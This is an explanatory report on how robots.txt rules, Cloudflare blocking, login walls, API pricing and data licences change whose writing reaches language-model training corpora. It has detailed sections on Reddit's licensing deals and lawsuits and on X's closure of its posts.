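# How Website and API Restrictions Change Whose Writing Language Models Learn From

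## How web text reaches a model and how a site can withhold it

Large language models learn to write by predicting the next word across a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus, most of which comes from public web pages. For years few site owners objected to developers copying their pages, but since 2023 Reddit, X, Stack Overflow and many news publishers have restricted it, and some now sell access. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) tracked the change across 14,000 web domains. In mid-2023, about 1% of the tokens (words or parts of words) in three widely used corpora came from sites that completely blocked at least one AI-related crawler. By April 2024, the share from sites with such blocks was 5–7%.

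If a model is trained on less writing from one community and more from another, its answers might favour different values, support different policies, or sound overconfident. Whether they do depends on the technical and commercial steps between a web page and a model's answer, starting with how developers obtain the text.

### From a page to a corpus

A crawler is a program that fetches a page, stores it and follows its links to other pages. OpenAI runs GPTBot, and Anthropic runs ClaudeBot. Many developers also rely on Common Crawl, a public archive of pages collected since 2008 by its own crawler, CCBot. Anyone can download the archive in bulk. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) reports that filtered versions of it made up over 80% of the training text of GPT-3 and of Meta's Llama. A site's text can therefore end up in a model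 even if the model's developer never crawled the site.

Text can also reach a model through an API or a licence. A platform may offer an API, an interface that gives other programs its posts as structured data, free or for a fee. Its owner may also sign a licence, then deliver the text or let the buyer's crawler collect it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the Wall Street Journal, Le Monde and several other papers allowed OpenAI's crawlers under such agreements but refused others.

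Developers then strip out menus and page code, drop languages they do not want, delete duplicates and discard pages that score badly on a measure of quality. That last step involves a lot of judgement. To build the FineWeb-Edu dataset, Hugging Face had a language model grade half a million snippets for educational quality, trained a smaller model to imitate the grades on a scale from 0 to 5, and kept text scoring 3 or more, which is under a tenth of the tokens in the parent dataset. Filters like this change whose writing stays in the dataset even if no site withholds anything. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite earlier work showing that some filters disproportionately remove text from and about minorities.

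Weighting comes last. If source *i* supplies nᵢ tokens and the developer samples it with weight wᵢ, its share of the training mix is

shareᵢ = wᵢnᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼnⱼ

Suppose news supplies 10 of every 100 tokens in a training corpus, and the outlets that supply half of that news withdraw their text. News falls to 5 of 95 tokens, or about 5.3%. The developer can restore the 10% share by sampling the remaining news twice as often, but all of it then comes from the outlets that did not withdraw.

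### How a site refuses

The commonest refusal is a text file called robots.txt, which web administrators have used since 1994 to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone. Four lines ask OpenAI's training crawler and Common Crawl's to stay out:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /
```

The "User-agent" line names a crawler, and the slash stands for every page on the site. Any crawler the file doesn't name may copy the site. If the owner leaves out the last two lines, GPTBot stays away, but Common Crawl keeps copying the site, and OpenAI can download that copy like anyone else. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025), a paper on contract law, points out that an owner who has never heard of a bot can stop it only by disallowing all bots, including those of search engines.

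Newer signals specify which uses of a page a site allows or refuses, instead of which crawlers. The network company Cloudflare introduced one in 2025, a line in robots.txt that reads "Content-Signal: ai-train=no". Another is a "noai" tag in the page itself. In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) found this tag on only 17 of the 10,000 most popular domains.

Whether a site withholds its writing from language models depends partly on who hosts it, because often the owner never chose the setting. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, crawled 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites in October 2026. Between 0.70% and 3.82% of them opted out, depending on the country, and the default settings of shop platforms and hosting firms accounted for 15% to 78% of those opt-outs. When a vendor's software opts out by default, 60% to 95% of its sites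 do so, compared with at most 2.1% when the owner has to switch the setting on. Liu and colleagues found similar inertia among professional artists. About 75% of those they surveyed wanted to disallow AI crawlers, but the single button that does this on Squarespace had been used on only 17% of the artists' sites hosted there.

Terms of service can set more specific restrictions than robots.txt, such as a ban on training but not on research. Longpre and colleagues found that terms restricting crawling or AI use covered 45% of the tokens in C4, a corpus that Google released in 2019, far more than robots.txt restrictions did. A site's terms and its robots.txt often contradicted each other. Most crawlers ignore the terms, which are mainly useful in court, so the terms probably affect the composition of a corpus (the share of its tokens that comes from each site or community) less than the 45%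 figure suggests.

A login wall stops any crawler without an account, even one that ignores robots.txt, because the server sends the text only to account holders. A platform that once let anyone download its posts in bulk through an API can charge for access, limit the volume or forbid training in the contract. Login walls and API restrictions also affect researchers and archivists, who used the same free access.

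In network-level blocking, the server, or a company that handles its traffic, recognises the crawler and returns an error, a CAPTCHA or even fake content. In October 2024, Liu and colleagues requested the 10,000 most popular sites under an ordinary browser's name and again under the names of two Anthropic crawlers. At least 14% of the sites blocked the crawlers, and only 2% of those sites also restricted them in robots.txt. Surveys that check only robots.txt therefore miss many blocks. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, found that the news and misinformation sites in their sample blocked crawlers solely by the name they declare, which a crawler can evade by declaring a different one.

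Cloudflare matters most here because, by its own figure, more than 20% of web domains sit behind its network. In July 2024 it launched a one-click "Block AI Bots" option. Liu and colleagues tested the option that autumn and found that it stopped 17 AI crawlers. Of the popular Cloudflare sites whose setting they could determine, 5.7% had turned it on. More than a million customers had done so by the time Cloudflare announced that it would ask each new domain whether to block AI crawlers, according to Computer Weekly's *Cloudflare to let customers block AI web crawlers*. It began asking in July 2025 and also opened Pay-Per-Crawl, a marketplace for charging crawlers. Cloudflare's chief strategy officer, Stephanie Cohen, described the change to The National (2025) as control "by default", though in practice the owner of each new domain chose whether to block them.

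Cloudflare's present arrangement for blocking AI training dates from 15 September 2026. Google, Apple and Microsoft each use one crawler to gather pages for both search and training, so a site that blocked it would disappear from their search results. In July 2026, *Your site, your rules* (Lee and Becker) announced that Cloudflare would start blocking those three crawlers for every customer who blocked training. Cloudflare then dropped the plan (Rijo, 2026, *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*). A new setting, Disallow AI Training, blocks the training-only crawlers of Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI at the network. It lets the three search crawlers in but adds a request to robots.txt asking their operators not to use the site for training. A stricter setting still blocks all of these crawlers, including those used for search. About 17% of Cloudflare's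 sites block training, and domains that rely on advertising now disallow it by default (Rijo, 2026, *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training*).

For three of the largest collectors, Google, Apple and Microsoft, sites again rely on a request instead of a network block to keep their text out of AI training. Google and Apple honour the request, according to *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (Southern, 2026), and Microsoft aims to read the new rule from early 2027.

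### Crawlers for training and crawlers for retrieval

A model can learn from a page during training, or a program can fetch the page while the model is answering a question, which is called retrieval. Companies give their training and retrieval crawlers different names. Rules in robots.txt apply to crawlers by name, so a rule against GPTBot doesn't stop ChatGPT-User from fetching the same article.

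| Operator | Name that controls training | Names that control search or retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot, ChatGPT-User |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-User |
| Google | Google-Extended | Googlebot |
| Apple | Applebot-Extended | Applebot |
| Common Crawl | CCBot | none |

Google-Extended and Applebot-Extended are only labels. Googlebot fetches the page either way, and the label governs whether Google may train on it.

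Many owners want to block training but allow retrieval, since a chatbot that cites them may send readers. In the late summer of 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 10.6% of the million most visited sites fully blocked OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, while 6.5% fully blocked its retrieval agent, ChatGPT-User. A newspaper that blocks only training can still influence individual answers through retrieval, but when the model answers without retrieval, it draws on what it learned from other people's text. Measuring how a restriction affects the model itself therefore requires switching retrieval off.

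An article can end up in training data even if its publisher blocked the training crawler. If a company trains on its users' conversations, an article that its assistant fetched for a user can enter the next corpus as part of the chat log. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti raise this possibility, which nobody outside the companies can measure.

### How far crawlers comply

There is fairly good evidence that most declared training crawlers from large companies obey robots.txt. Liu and colleagues set up two websites, one with a robots.txt that disallowed all crawlers and one that disallowed AI crawlers by name, and logged visits from September 2024 to March 2025. Nine AI crawlers visited without being prompted. Seven obeyed the file, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot, CCBot and Meta's crawler. Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, fetched the file but copied the pages anyway. ChatGPT-User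 visited once without fetching the file.

Compliance looked worse for retrieval even then. When the same team prompted assistants to visit the sites, ChatGPT's and Meta's built-in fetchers obeyed robots.txt, but 20 of the 23 third-party fetchers that ChatGPT add-ons used never requested the file.

Since then the largest assistant has changed its behaviour. Between September and November 2026, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, tested the search services that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI offer to programmers. Anthropic's fetcher requested robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests, while OpenAI's and xAI's never requested it. The test sites allowed all crawlers, so the tests could not show a fetcher breaking a prohibition, but the paper infers that a fetcher that never reads the rules cannot be following them. This is consistent with OpenAI's documentation,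 which states that for user-initiated fetches "robots.txt rules may not apply". xAI's fetcher also identifies itself as an ordinary Mac browser and spreads its requests over more than a thousand networks, so sites cannot block it by name.

Crawlers obey strict directives less often than mild ones, according to field measurements reviewed in *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a benchmark for online shops. Some apparent disobedience comes from unrelated scrapers that use the names of well-behaved bots, as Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues note.

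The alarming figures come from TollBit, which sells bot monitoring and content licences and so benefits when publishers worry. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) put the share of AI bot requests that bypassed robots.txt at 13.26% in the second quarter of 2025, and Digiday reported TollBit's fourth-quarter figure as 30%. PPC Land (2026) reported that TollBit found about 15% of identified page-fetching agents in Europe reaching disallowed pages in the first half of 2026. The 2026 figure covers only retrieval agents, while the two earlier figures cover all AI bots, so the three do not form a trend. They also do not contradict Liu and colleagues, who found good compliance mostly among training crawlers.

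No one has good measurements of crawling under false names. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a payment protocol, recounts that in August 2025 Cloudflare documented the search company Perplexity using undeclared names and rotating networks to reach sites that had disallowed its declared crawler. A training crawler that did the same would appear in a site's log as many human readers.

### What legal force a refusal has

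European Union law gives opt-outs some legal force. The 2019 copyright directive permits text and data mining of lawfully accessible material unless the rightholder has reserved that use, by machine-readable means if the material is online. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to identify and respect these reservations. But as Lawenda points out, the person who controls robots.txt is often not the rightholder. This is especially true of forums, where users write the posts but the company controls the file.

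*Putting GenAI on Notice* concludes that robots.txt is voluntary in the United States and that ignoring it is not clearly illegal. *The Liabilities of Robots.txt* (2025) goes further and argues that violations may carry legal consequences. A site may also have a contract claim under its terms of service. Courts have not settled the matter. One recent ruling, cited in *Get In, Decide, Prove*, concerns agents rather than training. In August 2026, appeal judges lifted a temporary order that a retailer had won against a shopping agent that worked inside its users' accounts.

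### Text collected before the refusal

A rule added to robots.txt applies only to future crawls and does not remove text already collected. The C4 corpus comes from an April 2019 crawl, and the crawls used for two other corpora, RefinedWeb and Dolma, end in February 2023 and June 2023. OpenAI announced only in August 2023 that site owners could use robots.txt to block GPTBot, so no GPTBot rule kept a page out of any of the three. Developers and researchers have copies of these corpora, and models trained on them retain what they learned.

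Text collected before a site blocks a crawler can remain in training datasets. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that over 20% of the FineWeb-Edu tokens that Common Crawl gathered before 2024 came from pages that their domains had closed to its crawler by August 2025. A site's robots.txt also covers only direct visits to that site, so a crawler can still collect a post from any other site that has quoted or mirrored it and admits the crawler.

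Closures should therefore affect recent text most. A developer can still train on old Reddit threads and newspaper columns about a dispute that people had argued out online by 2022. If the dispute arose in 2025, the developer has only text from open sites and text it paid for. Longpre and colleagues expected crawls that respect robots.txt to shift away from news, forums and social media and towards the sites of organisations and shops.

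### From the corpus to an answer

For a closure to change what a model tells its users, five things have to happen in sequence.

1. A site restricts its text.
2. Collectors comply, or a barrier stops them.
3. The composition of the corpus shifts, and filtering, weighting, licences and old copies do not make up the loss.
4. The base model, meaning the model after pretraining alone, gives different answers from the ones it would otherwise have given.
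5. The difference survives post-training, the later training that turns a base model into an assistant and that developers use in part to steer its opinions and manner.

The effect can disappear at any stage. For example, two newspapers may make such similar arguments that removing one doesn't change what the model learns, or post-training may override a slant the model learned from the corpus.

Researchers look for changes in several aspects of a model's answers, including its default values and its stances. Default values are the priorities a model shows when nobody has told it which to adopt. For example, a model might regularly put homeless shelters ahead of tax cuts when users ask how a city should spend a surplus. A stance is narrower, and means that the model consistently supports or opposes a particular policy, such as arguing for rent control however the user words the question.

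Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Of a hundred claims that a well-calibrated model rates as 80% likely, about eighty turn out true. Such a model can still strongly favor one side on questions of value, where there are no established answers to check it against.

Opinion match compares the spread of a model's answers with the spread of opinion in a population. If 60% of a country's adults favour a policy and 40% oppose it, a model that answers in favour about 60% of the time matches them. A model that answers in favour every time agrees with the majority but matches the country badly.

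## Reddit: from free archive to licensed supplier

Reddit is a discussion site, founded in 2005, where users post links and comments in themed communities called subreddits and vote each other's contributions up or down. AI developers have used the votes to choose which web pages to train on, and have also trained on the comments themselves. Both uses were free until 2023. Since then Reddit has ended most free access to its posts, sold access to Google and OpenAI, and sued companies that it accuses of taking the text anyway.

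### Votes that chose the training text

OpenAI built the corpus for GPT-2, its 2019 language model, from pages linked on Reddit. Radford, Wu and colleagues explain in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019) that they wanted pages a person had found worthwhile, but that checking the web by hand would have cost too much. They therefore collected pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three karma (roughly upvotes minus downvotes). After they removed duplicates and all of Wikipedia, the corpus, called WebText, contained about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. It included no links posted after December 2017.

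Reddit users wrote very little of WebText, which is mostly news stories, blog posts and reference pages that they shared. A shared page needed only three votes to be included, but a page that nobody had posted on Reddit was left out, however good it was.

The same votes had more influence on GPT-3. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues report that an enlarged WebText made up 19 billion of the 499 billion available tokens, or 3.8%, but 22% of the training mix, because they sampled it more heavily. They also filtered Common Crawl, which supplied another 60% of the mix, using a classifier trained to recognise pages resembling WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books. Reddit users' preferences therefore influenced most of GPT-3's training data, including pages that no Reddit user had shared.

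Developers still use Reddit this way. For DCLM-Baseline, a widely used open corpus, Li, Fang and colleagues (*DataComp-LM*, 2024) trained their quality filter partly on high-scoring posts from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a subreddit where people explain things in simple language, and kept roughly the top tenth of pages. Such a filter works without new Reddit posts, so developers can keep applying past voters' preferences to new web pages however much Reddit restricts access.

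### The archive of posts

Reddit's own posts reached developers mainly through Pushshift, an archive that Jason Baumgartner started in 2015. Pushshift's software copied posts through Reddit's free API, and Baumgartner put them online as monthly files. *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (Baumgartner, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020) counts 651 million posts and 5.6 billion comments between June 2005 and April 2019. Most of the files' users were academics, but the files also suited AI developers, who could download nearly the whole site without crawling it. Meta trained its OPT models partly on these files.

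The clearest figures for Reddit's share of a corpus come from Dolma, which the Allen Institute for AI built for its open OLMo models. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (*Dolma*, 2024) took Reddit text from Pushshift, covering December 2005 to March 2023. They discarded comments that were shorter than 500 characters or had fewer than three votes, along with banned and adult subreddits. The remaining text made up 89 billion of Dolma's 3,059 billion tokens, or 2.9%, about twenty times what Wikipedia supplied. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish comparable figures for their current models.

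The Allen Institute's OLMo 2 models, released in late 2024, learned mostly from DCLM-Baseline, and their pretraining mix had no separate Reddit portion. The institute still had the old Reddit files, so lack of access cannot be the whole explanation, though legal caution may be part of it. A fall in Reddit's share of a corpus is therefore weak evidence that Reddit's restrictions caused the fall.

### Whose votes and whose writing

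When OpenAI was collecting WebText, American Reddit users were mostly male and mostly young. The Pew Research Center reported in 2016 that 67% were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Among those who got news on the site, 47% called themselves liberal and 13% conservative, while about 24% of all American adults called themselves liberal.

Reddit's audience has since broadened but still leans the same way. In Pew's 2023 survey, 22% of American adults said they used Reddit, including 27% of men and 17% of women, and use varied most by age.

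| Age group | Share who used Reddit in 2023 |
|---|---|
| 18–29 | 44% |
| 30–49 | 31% |
| 50–64 | 11% |
| 65 and over | 3% |

By 2025 Pew put the figure for all adults at 26%, with Democrats more likely than Republicans to use the site.

Americans are the largest group that Reddit reports, but they are no longer a majority. On Reddit's *Third Quarter 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), chief executive Steve Huffman said that Reddit had 444 million weekly users and that 190 million Americans visit each week, about 43% of the total. Use is growing faster abroad, and Huffman attributed much of that growth to machine translation, which Reddit offers in 30 languages. Some of the new foreign users are reading translated posts, so Americans may write a larger share of the text than their share of users suggests.

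These surveys describe Reddit's users, most of whom seldom write anything. A small number of frequent posters produce much of the text, and no survey has shown how they differ from the readers. Filtering by votes narrows the group further. In a subreddit where most members agree about politics, a comment that offends them is unlikely to reach three votes, so a corpus built with Dolma's rule probably overrepresents each community's majority view.

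If a developer loses access to Reddit, its models learn from fewer young, male, American and liberal writers. How the corpus shifts overall depends on what replaces Reddit, since company websites would supply a different mix of writing than another forum would. Researchers have trained models on text from chosen Reddit communities to test whether the views in it appear in the models' answers.

### How Reddit closed the free routes

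Reddit first restricted its data by announcing in April 2023 that heavy users of its API would have to pay. Huffman told the New York Times that the site held things people would otherwise say only in therapy, and that "we don't need to give all of that value" to the world's largest companies for free (Fortune, 2023).

Reddit charged $0.24 per 1,000 API requests. The developer of Apollo, a popular phone app for reading Reddit, calculated that the fees would come to about $20 million a year and shut the app down. On 12 June, moderators, the volunteers who run subreddits, began making them private in protest. Nearly 9,000 subreddits went private that week, and more than 4,000 were still private on the Friday, according to a tracker cited by Fortune (2023). Reddit kept the fees, arguing that supporting the busiest apps cost too much and that most API users would still pay nothing.

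Reddit's restrictions on Pushshift affected training data more than the protest did. In May 2023 Reddit cut off Pushshift's API access, saying it had broken the terms, and later let it back only as a tool for moderators. Pushshift's public archive, which had supplied data for Dolma and OPT, stopped growing.

Reddit then began licensing its data. In the prospectus for its 2024 stock-market listing, it disclosed data contracts signed that January, worth $203 million in total and running for two to three years. The best known was with Google. OpenAI signed a deal in May 2024, and Sherwood News' *Reddit bounces on report that it's in talks with Google, OpenAI* gives a reported price of $60 million a year for each company. OpenAI receives posts through the API as structured data, including new posts as they appear.

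On 1 July 2024 Reddit changed its robots.txt to disallow every crawler, but it sends Google a different file that lets Googlebot in. This account comes from a court filing by SerpApi, a scraping company that Reddit is suing, which Rijo (2026) summarises in *Reddit faces antitrust counterclaims over $60m Google-only crawler deal*. SerpApi has an interest in the matter, but others have confirmed the main facts. Microsoft said publicly that Bing had stopped crawling Reddit because of the change. Three days after the change, a consultant used Google's testing tool to see what Reddit sends Googlebot and got a version that still allowed indexing. According to the filing, DuckDuckGo, Mojeek and Qwant also lost new Reddit threads. Common Crawl's crawler obeyed robots.txt when Liu and colleagues tested it, so its archive should contain almost no Reddit pages crawled since the change.

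Reddit had promised to exempt organisations such as the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that preserves old web pages, from its access restrictions. In August 2025 it withdrew the exemption for nearly all of its site except the home page. Reddit said that AI companies had been scraping its posts from the Archive's copies.

Reddit restricted access further in 2026. On 30 September it announced that on 13 November it would end its RSS feeds, which let any program fetch a subreddit's newest posts without logging in. It stopped taking new requests for public API access on 31 October. Unregistered apps will begin to lose access on 12 January 2027, and public access will end for everyone else in March, according to *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027* (Rijo, 2026). Bots, moderation tools and research projects must move to Reddit's developer platform or sign a commercial agreement.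 In August, Reddit had said it would "continue to support limited public API access".

Reddit blames scraping for its decision to remove RSS feeds, but some users doubt that this is the whole reason. *Reddit to Remove RSS* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the developer Jeff Johnson, who points out that Reddit already limited how often programs could fetch the feeds and could have tightened those limits. Reddit also has commercial motives for its next step, a test planned for the last quarter of 2026 that would show the site only to logged-in users. *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google* (Vargas, 2026) lists better ad targeting and protecting user engagement among the test's aims, alongside keeping AI companies from scraping.

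### What the licences earn, and the dispute with Google

Reddit does not report licensing income separately but includes it in "other revenue", which is therefore an upper limit on licensing income. In the third quarter of 2025, other revenue was $36 million out of a total of $585 million, or 6.2%. In the second quarter of 2026, total revenue was $805 million and advertising revenue was $762 million, according to eMarketer's *Reddit posts 64% ad revenue jump, but Google dispute clouds outlook*, which leaves $43 million, or 5.3%, in other revenue. Licensing income has grown much more slowly than advertising, as one would expect from fixed-fee contracts.

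Most of the money therefore depends on people visiting Reddit, and Google's AI Overviews reduce those visits. They answer questions at the top of the search page, sometimes from Reddit threads, so fewer people click through and see Reddit's ads. Reddit may lose more in advertising this way than the $60 million a year Google pays for Reddit's text.

Reddit was seeking different terms by 2025. Bloomberg reported that year that Reddit was in early talks with Google and OpenAI about dynamic pricing, under which it would earn more as its posts became more important to AI answers. The reported talks also covered ways to send the companies' users to Reddit to contribute. According to CFi.CN's *Reddit与谷歌AI协议谈判遇阻 股价重挫近6%* (2026), the talks with Google were deadlocked in July 2026, and Reddit was reconsidering the licence that allows Google to train models on Reddit users' posts. The timing fits the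 prospectus, since a three-year contract signed in January 2024 would run out in January 2027.

The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026) reported that Reddit's shares fell 21% after the company announced no new licences with its second-quarter results. They fell another 29% in October, after Reddit warned that its daily users could decline by a low double-digit percentage as Google sent fewer people to the site. In *Reddit, AI, and the Era of Data Silos*, ykevinzhang (2026) argues that Reddit should respond by charging more aggressively for its data.

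The outcome matters for training data because Google is one of only two large developers known to have a licence. If the contract lapses, Google presumably loses the right to train on new posts. CFi.CN suggests that Google has a reason to settle because doing so would keep the text from its competitors.

### What the courts have decided

Reddit has brought two main lawsuits over AI companies' use of its posts. Neither has produced a final judgment, and only the first is about training.

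Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court in June 2025, accusing it of scraping posts to train its Claude models. Reddit alleges that Anthropic's bots visited its site more than 100,000 times after Anthropic had said it was blocking them. Liu and colleagues later saw Anthropic's crawler obey robots.txt on their test sites, but this doesn't establish how Anthropic's bots behaved on Reddit.

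Reddit brought five claims against Anthropic under state law: breach of contract, unjust enrichment, trespass to chattels (here, interfering with Reddit's servers), interference with Reddit's contracts with its users, and unfair competition. It did not sue for copyright infringement, since its users own the copyright in their posts. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that it was really a copyright dispute. Federal copyright law displaces a state claim if the work is of a type copyright covers and the right claimed is equivalent to one copyright grants. A claim survives if it contains an extra element that makes it different in nature from a copyright claim.

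In March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson found that all five claims had such an element and sent the case back to state court. *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Reddit's posts were the kind of work that copyright covers, but the claims concerned how and why Anthropic had gained access, the load on Reddit's servers and Reddit's privacy promises to users. The order decided only which court would hear the case. Some of its sentences read like findings against Anthropic, including one that Reddit's user agreement binds the company, but they rest on allegations that Anthropic has not yet had to answer.

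The ruling still matters to developers. Several AI companies have defended training on books as fair use, which is a defence to copyright claims but not to breach of contract claims. If Reddit wins in state court, other sites could enforce their terms of service against companies that train on their text, even where users hold the copyright.

In the second case, filed in New York in October 2025, Reddit sued the AI search company Perplexity and three scraping companies, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy. Reddit alleges that they collected its posts from Google's search results. Daring Fireball's *Reddit Files Lawsuit Accusing ‘Data Scraper’ Companies of Stealing Its Information* (2025) recounts Reddit's claim that it created a test post only Google's crawler could reach, to catch the scraping, and that the post's contents appeared in Perplexity's answers within hours.

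Reddit relies on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that forbids bypassing technical barriers around copyrighted works. The barrier in this case is Google's SearchGuard, which uses CAPTCHAs and similar tests to keep automated programs out of the search results. SerpApi and Perplexity asked the court to dismiss the case.

On 31 July 2026 the court let most of Reddit's lawsuit against SerpApi proceed. The judge found that SearchGuard could count as an access barrier even though anyone can read the same results in a browser, and compared it to a door that uses facial recognition to admit only residents. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), Reddit could sue without owning its users' copyrights because the law gives a claim to any person injured, and Reddit had plausibly lost licence fees from Perplexity. The judge also gave weight to the harm to users if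 scrapers kept circulating posts on sensitive subjects that those users had deleted.

The judge dismissed a claim about tools for copying works because SearchGuard controls who can access the text, not what they do with it afterwards. The judge also dismissed Reddit's claims for unjust enrichment and unfair competition because they were copyright claims in substance. In California, Judge Thompson had found that similar claims against Anthropic went beyond copyright because they concerned Anthropic's access to Reddit itself. The scrapers in the New York case had instead taken the text from Google.

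A California judge had dismissed Google's own suit against SerpApi in July 2026, while allowing Google to refile. The New York court treated Reddit's case differently because Reddit had described specific licence terms that required partners to protect the data. Critics think both suits stretch the law. Masnick (2026), in *Judge Rejects Google’s Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, objects that Reddit's users hold the copyright and that SerpApi scraped Google, not Reddit.

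SerpApi replied in August with antitrust counterclaims, arguing that Reddit's separate robots.txt for Google helps Google monopolise search. It also points out that Google introduced SearchGuard only in January 2025, six months after Reddit blocked other crawlers, and takes this as a sign that Reddit blocked them for commercial reasons. Reddit's lawyer has conceded that Reddit is not bringing circumvention claims for 2024.

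Perplexity allegedly used the posts for retrieval, so this case will not directly decide what developers may train on. But the court's reasoning could also apply to a company that bypassed a CAPTCHA or login wall to collect training text.

### Who has which posts now

Licensed developers can get Reddit posts as users write them, while most open collections stop at about the time Reddit cut off Pushshift.

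| Collector | Posts up to early 2023 | Later posts |
|---|---|---|
| Google and OpenAI | Old archives and licensed data | Licensed data, including new posts |
| Common Crawl | Pages its crawler fetched | Almost none crawled since July 2024 |
| Open corpora built on Pushshift, such as Dolma | Pushshift files | None from Pushshift |
| Developers without a licence | Pushshift files | Volunteers' copies or scraping, at legal risk |

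The split is incomplete, as the last row shows. Volunteers have continued to publish monthly copies of Reddit since 2023, notably through the Arctic Shift project, so newer posts circulate without Reddit's permission. A developer who wants to publish a corpus, or who fears a lawsuit, has good reason to avoid these copies. They will also be harder to make once the public API closes.

Reddit grows so fast that an old copy of its text quickly goes out of date. Reddit reported in its prospectus that it had more than 16 billion comments by the end of 2023, nearly three times as many as Pushshift held in April 2019. An open corpus has almost nothing from Reddit on the 2024 US presidential election, for example, whereas OpenAI could use the whole discussion, including which comments users upvoted.

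The evidence for the closure is strong. Reddit's own announcements document the restrictions, and its accounts show income that includes the licences. The claim that the closure changed what models learn from is an inference, because neither Google nor OpenAI publishes how many Reddit tokens it trains on. Loeb & Loeb say only that the licences cover use in the two companies' AI tools, which could mean training, retrieval or both. Unlicensed companies may also hold more recent Reddit text than they admit, as Reddit alleges of Anthropic.

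Comparing the models' answers would not easily settle the matter. Even if a licensed company's model reflected recent Reddit opinion more closely than an unlicensed company's, the difference could come from their other training data or their post-training. Researchers would also need current Reddit posts for comparison, and from March 2027 they will have to get those through Reddit's own platform or a paid agreement.

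## X: a platform closed to others and used by its owner's models

Reddit sells its posts to some AI developers. X, called Twitter until July 2023, forbids developers to train large models on its posts but makes an exception for Grok, the model family of its owner, xAI. Grok is therefore an obvious choice for testing whether a platform's opinions affect a model's answers. But Grok also reads X posts while it answers and follows instructions that xAI changes often, so the opinions in its answers could come from those posts or instructions as well as from its training text.

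### How X closed its posts

Twitter used to make large amounts of its data available for free. From 2021, approved academics could fetch 10 million posts a month through its API, and volunteers published a 1% sample of all posts as monthly files. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022. That December, he wrote that OpenAI had been using Twitter's database for training and that he had "put that on pause for now".

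On 2 February 2023 Twitter announced that it would end free API access within a week. It delayed the cut-off until the spring, when paid plans replaced most of the free access. X later replaced its flat-rate plans with a charge for each post, as Duong (2026) reported in April in *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*.

| Plan | Price | Posts a developer could read each month | Cost per post at the limit |
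|---|---|---|---|
| Academic access, 2021–2023 | Free | 10 million | Nothing |
| Basic, 2023 | $100 a month | 10,000 | 1 cent |
| Pro, 2023 | $5,000 a month | 1 million | 0.5 cents |
| Pay-per-use, late 2026 | By the post | 3 million | 0.5 cents |

X listed the half-cent price in July 2026. Xpoz (2026), which sells an alternative to the API, found the price unchanged on 4 October. By then X had raised the monthly limit from 2 million posts to 3 million. Anyone who needs more must apply for an Enterprise contract. Wired reported in 2023 that these contracts started at $42,000 a month.

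On 30 June 2023, X began requiring an account to read posts. The next day, Musk limited each account to reading 600 posts a day, or 6,000 for paying users. He blamed "extreme levels of data scraping" and raised the limits within hours. Some users saw the error message "rate limit exceeded" (Fortune, 2023). X soon let logged-out visitors open single posts again, but not the conversations around them, so a crawler without an account finds few links to follow.

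X tightened its contracts more slowly. Twitter's old terms had allowed some crawling, though not scraping. In September 2023 X banned both without its prior written consent. Vidonne (2025), in *X ban using its content or API*, dates the ban aimed at AI training to 4 June 2025, when X's developer terms first prohibited using posts to "fine-tune or train a foundation or frontier model". X repeats the rule in its guidance for developers but adds "with the exception of Grok".

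The training ban and the monthly limit matter more than the price. If a post averages 50 tokens, which is a generous estimate, a developer would need about 1.8 billion posts to match the 89 billion tokens of Reddit text in the Dolma corpus. At half a cent each, the posts would cost around $9 million, which a large AI company could easily afford, but collecting them at 3 million a month would take 49 years. An Enterprise contract could lift the limit, but the developer would also need X to waive the training ban.

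Sharing an existing collection of posts is also hard. X's *Developer Policy* generally lets a developer pass on only post IDs, and no more than 1.5 million of them to one recipient in 30 days. The recipient must then fetch each post from X, which costs $7,500 for 1.5 million posts at the current price. They cannot retrieve posts that the posts' writers have since deleted.

X's restrictions probably took less text away from other developers than Reddit's did. Neither GPT-3's training mix nor Dolma had a separate Twitter portion, and posts are so short that even a large number of them adds few tokens. OpenAI may have lost more than makers of open corpora if Musk described its access correctly, but how much Twitter text it trained on is not public.

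### What the courts let X forbid

Courts may not enforce X's terms in full. In 2023 X sued Bright Data, an Israeli company that collects and sells public web data, for breach of contract, trespass to X's servers and other wrongs under state law. Judge William Alsup dismissed the case in May 2024. He rejected the claims about access because X had not plausibly alleged that the scraping harmed its servers.

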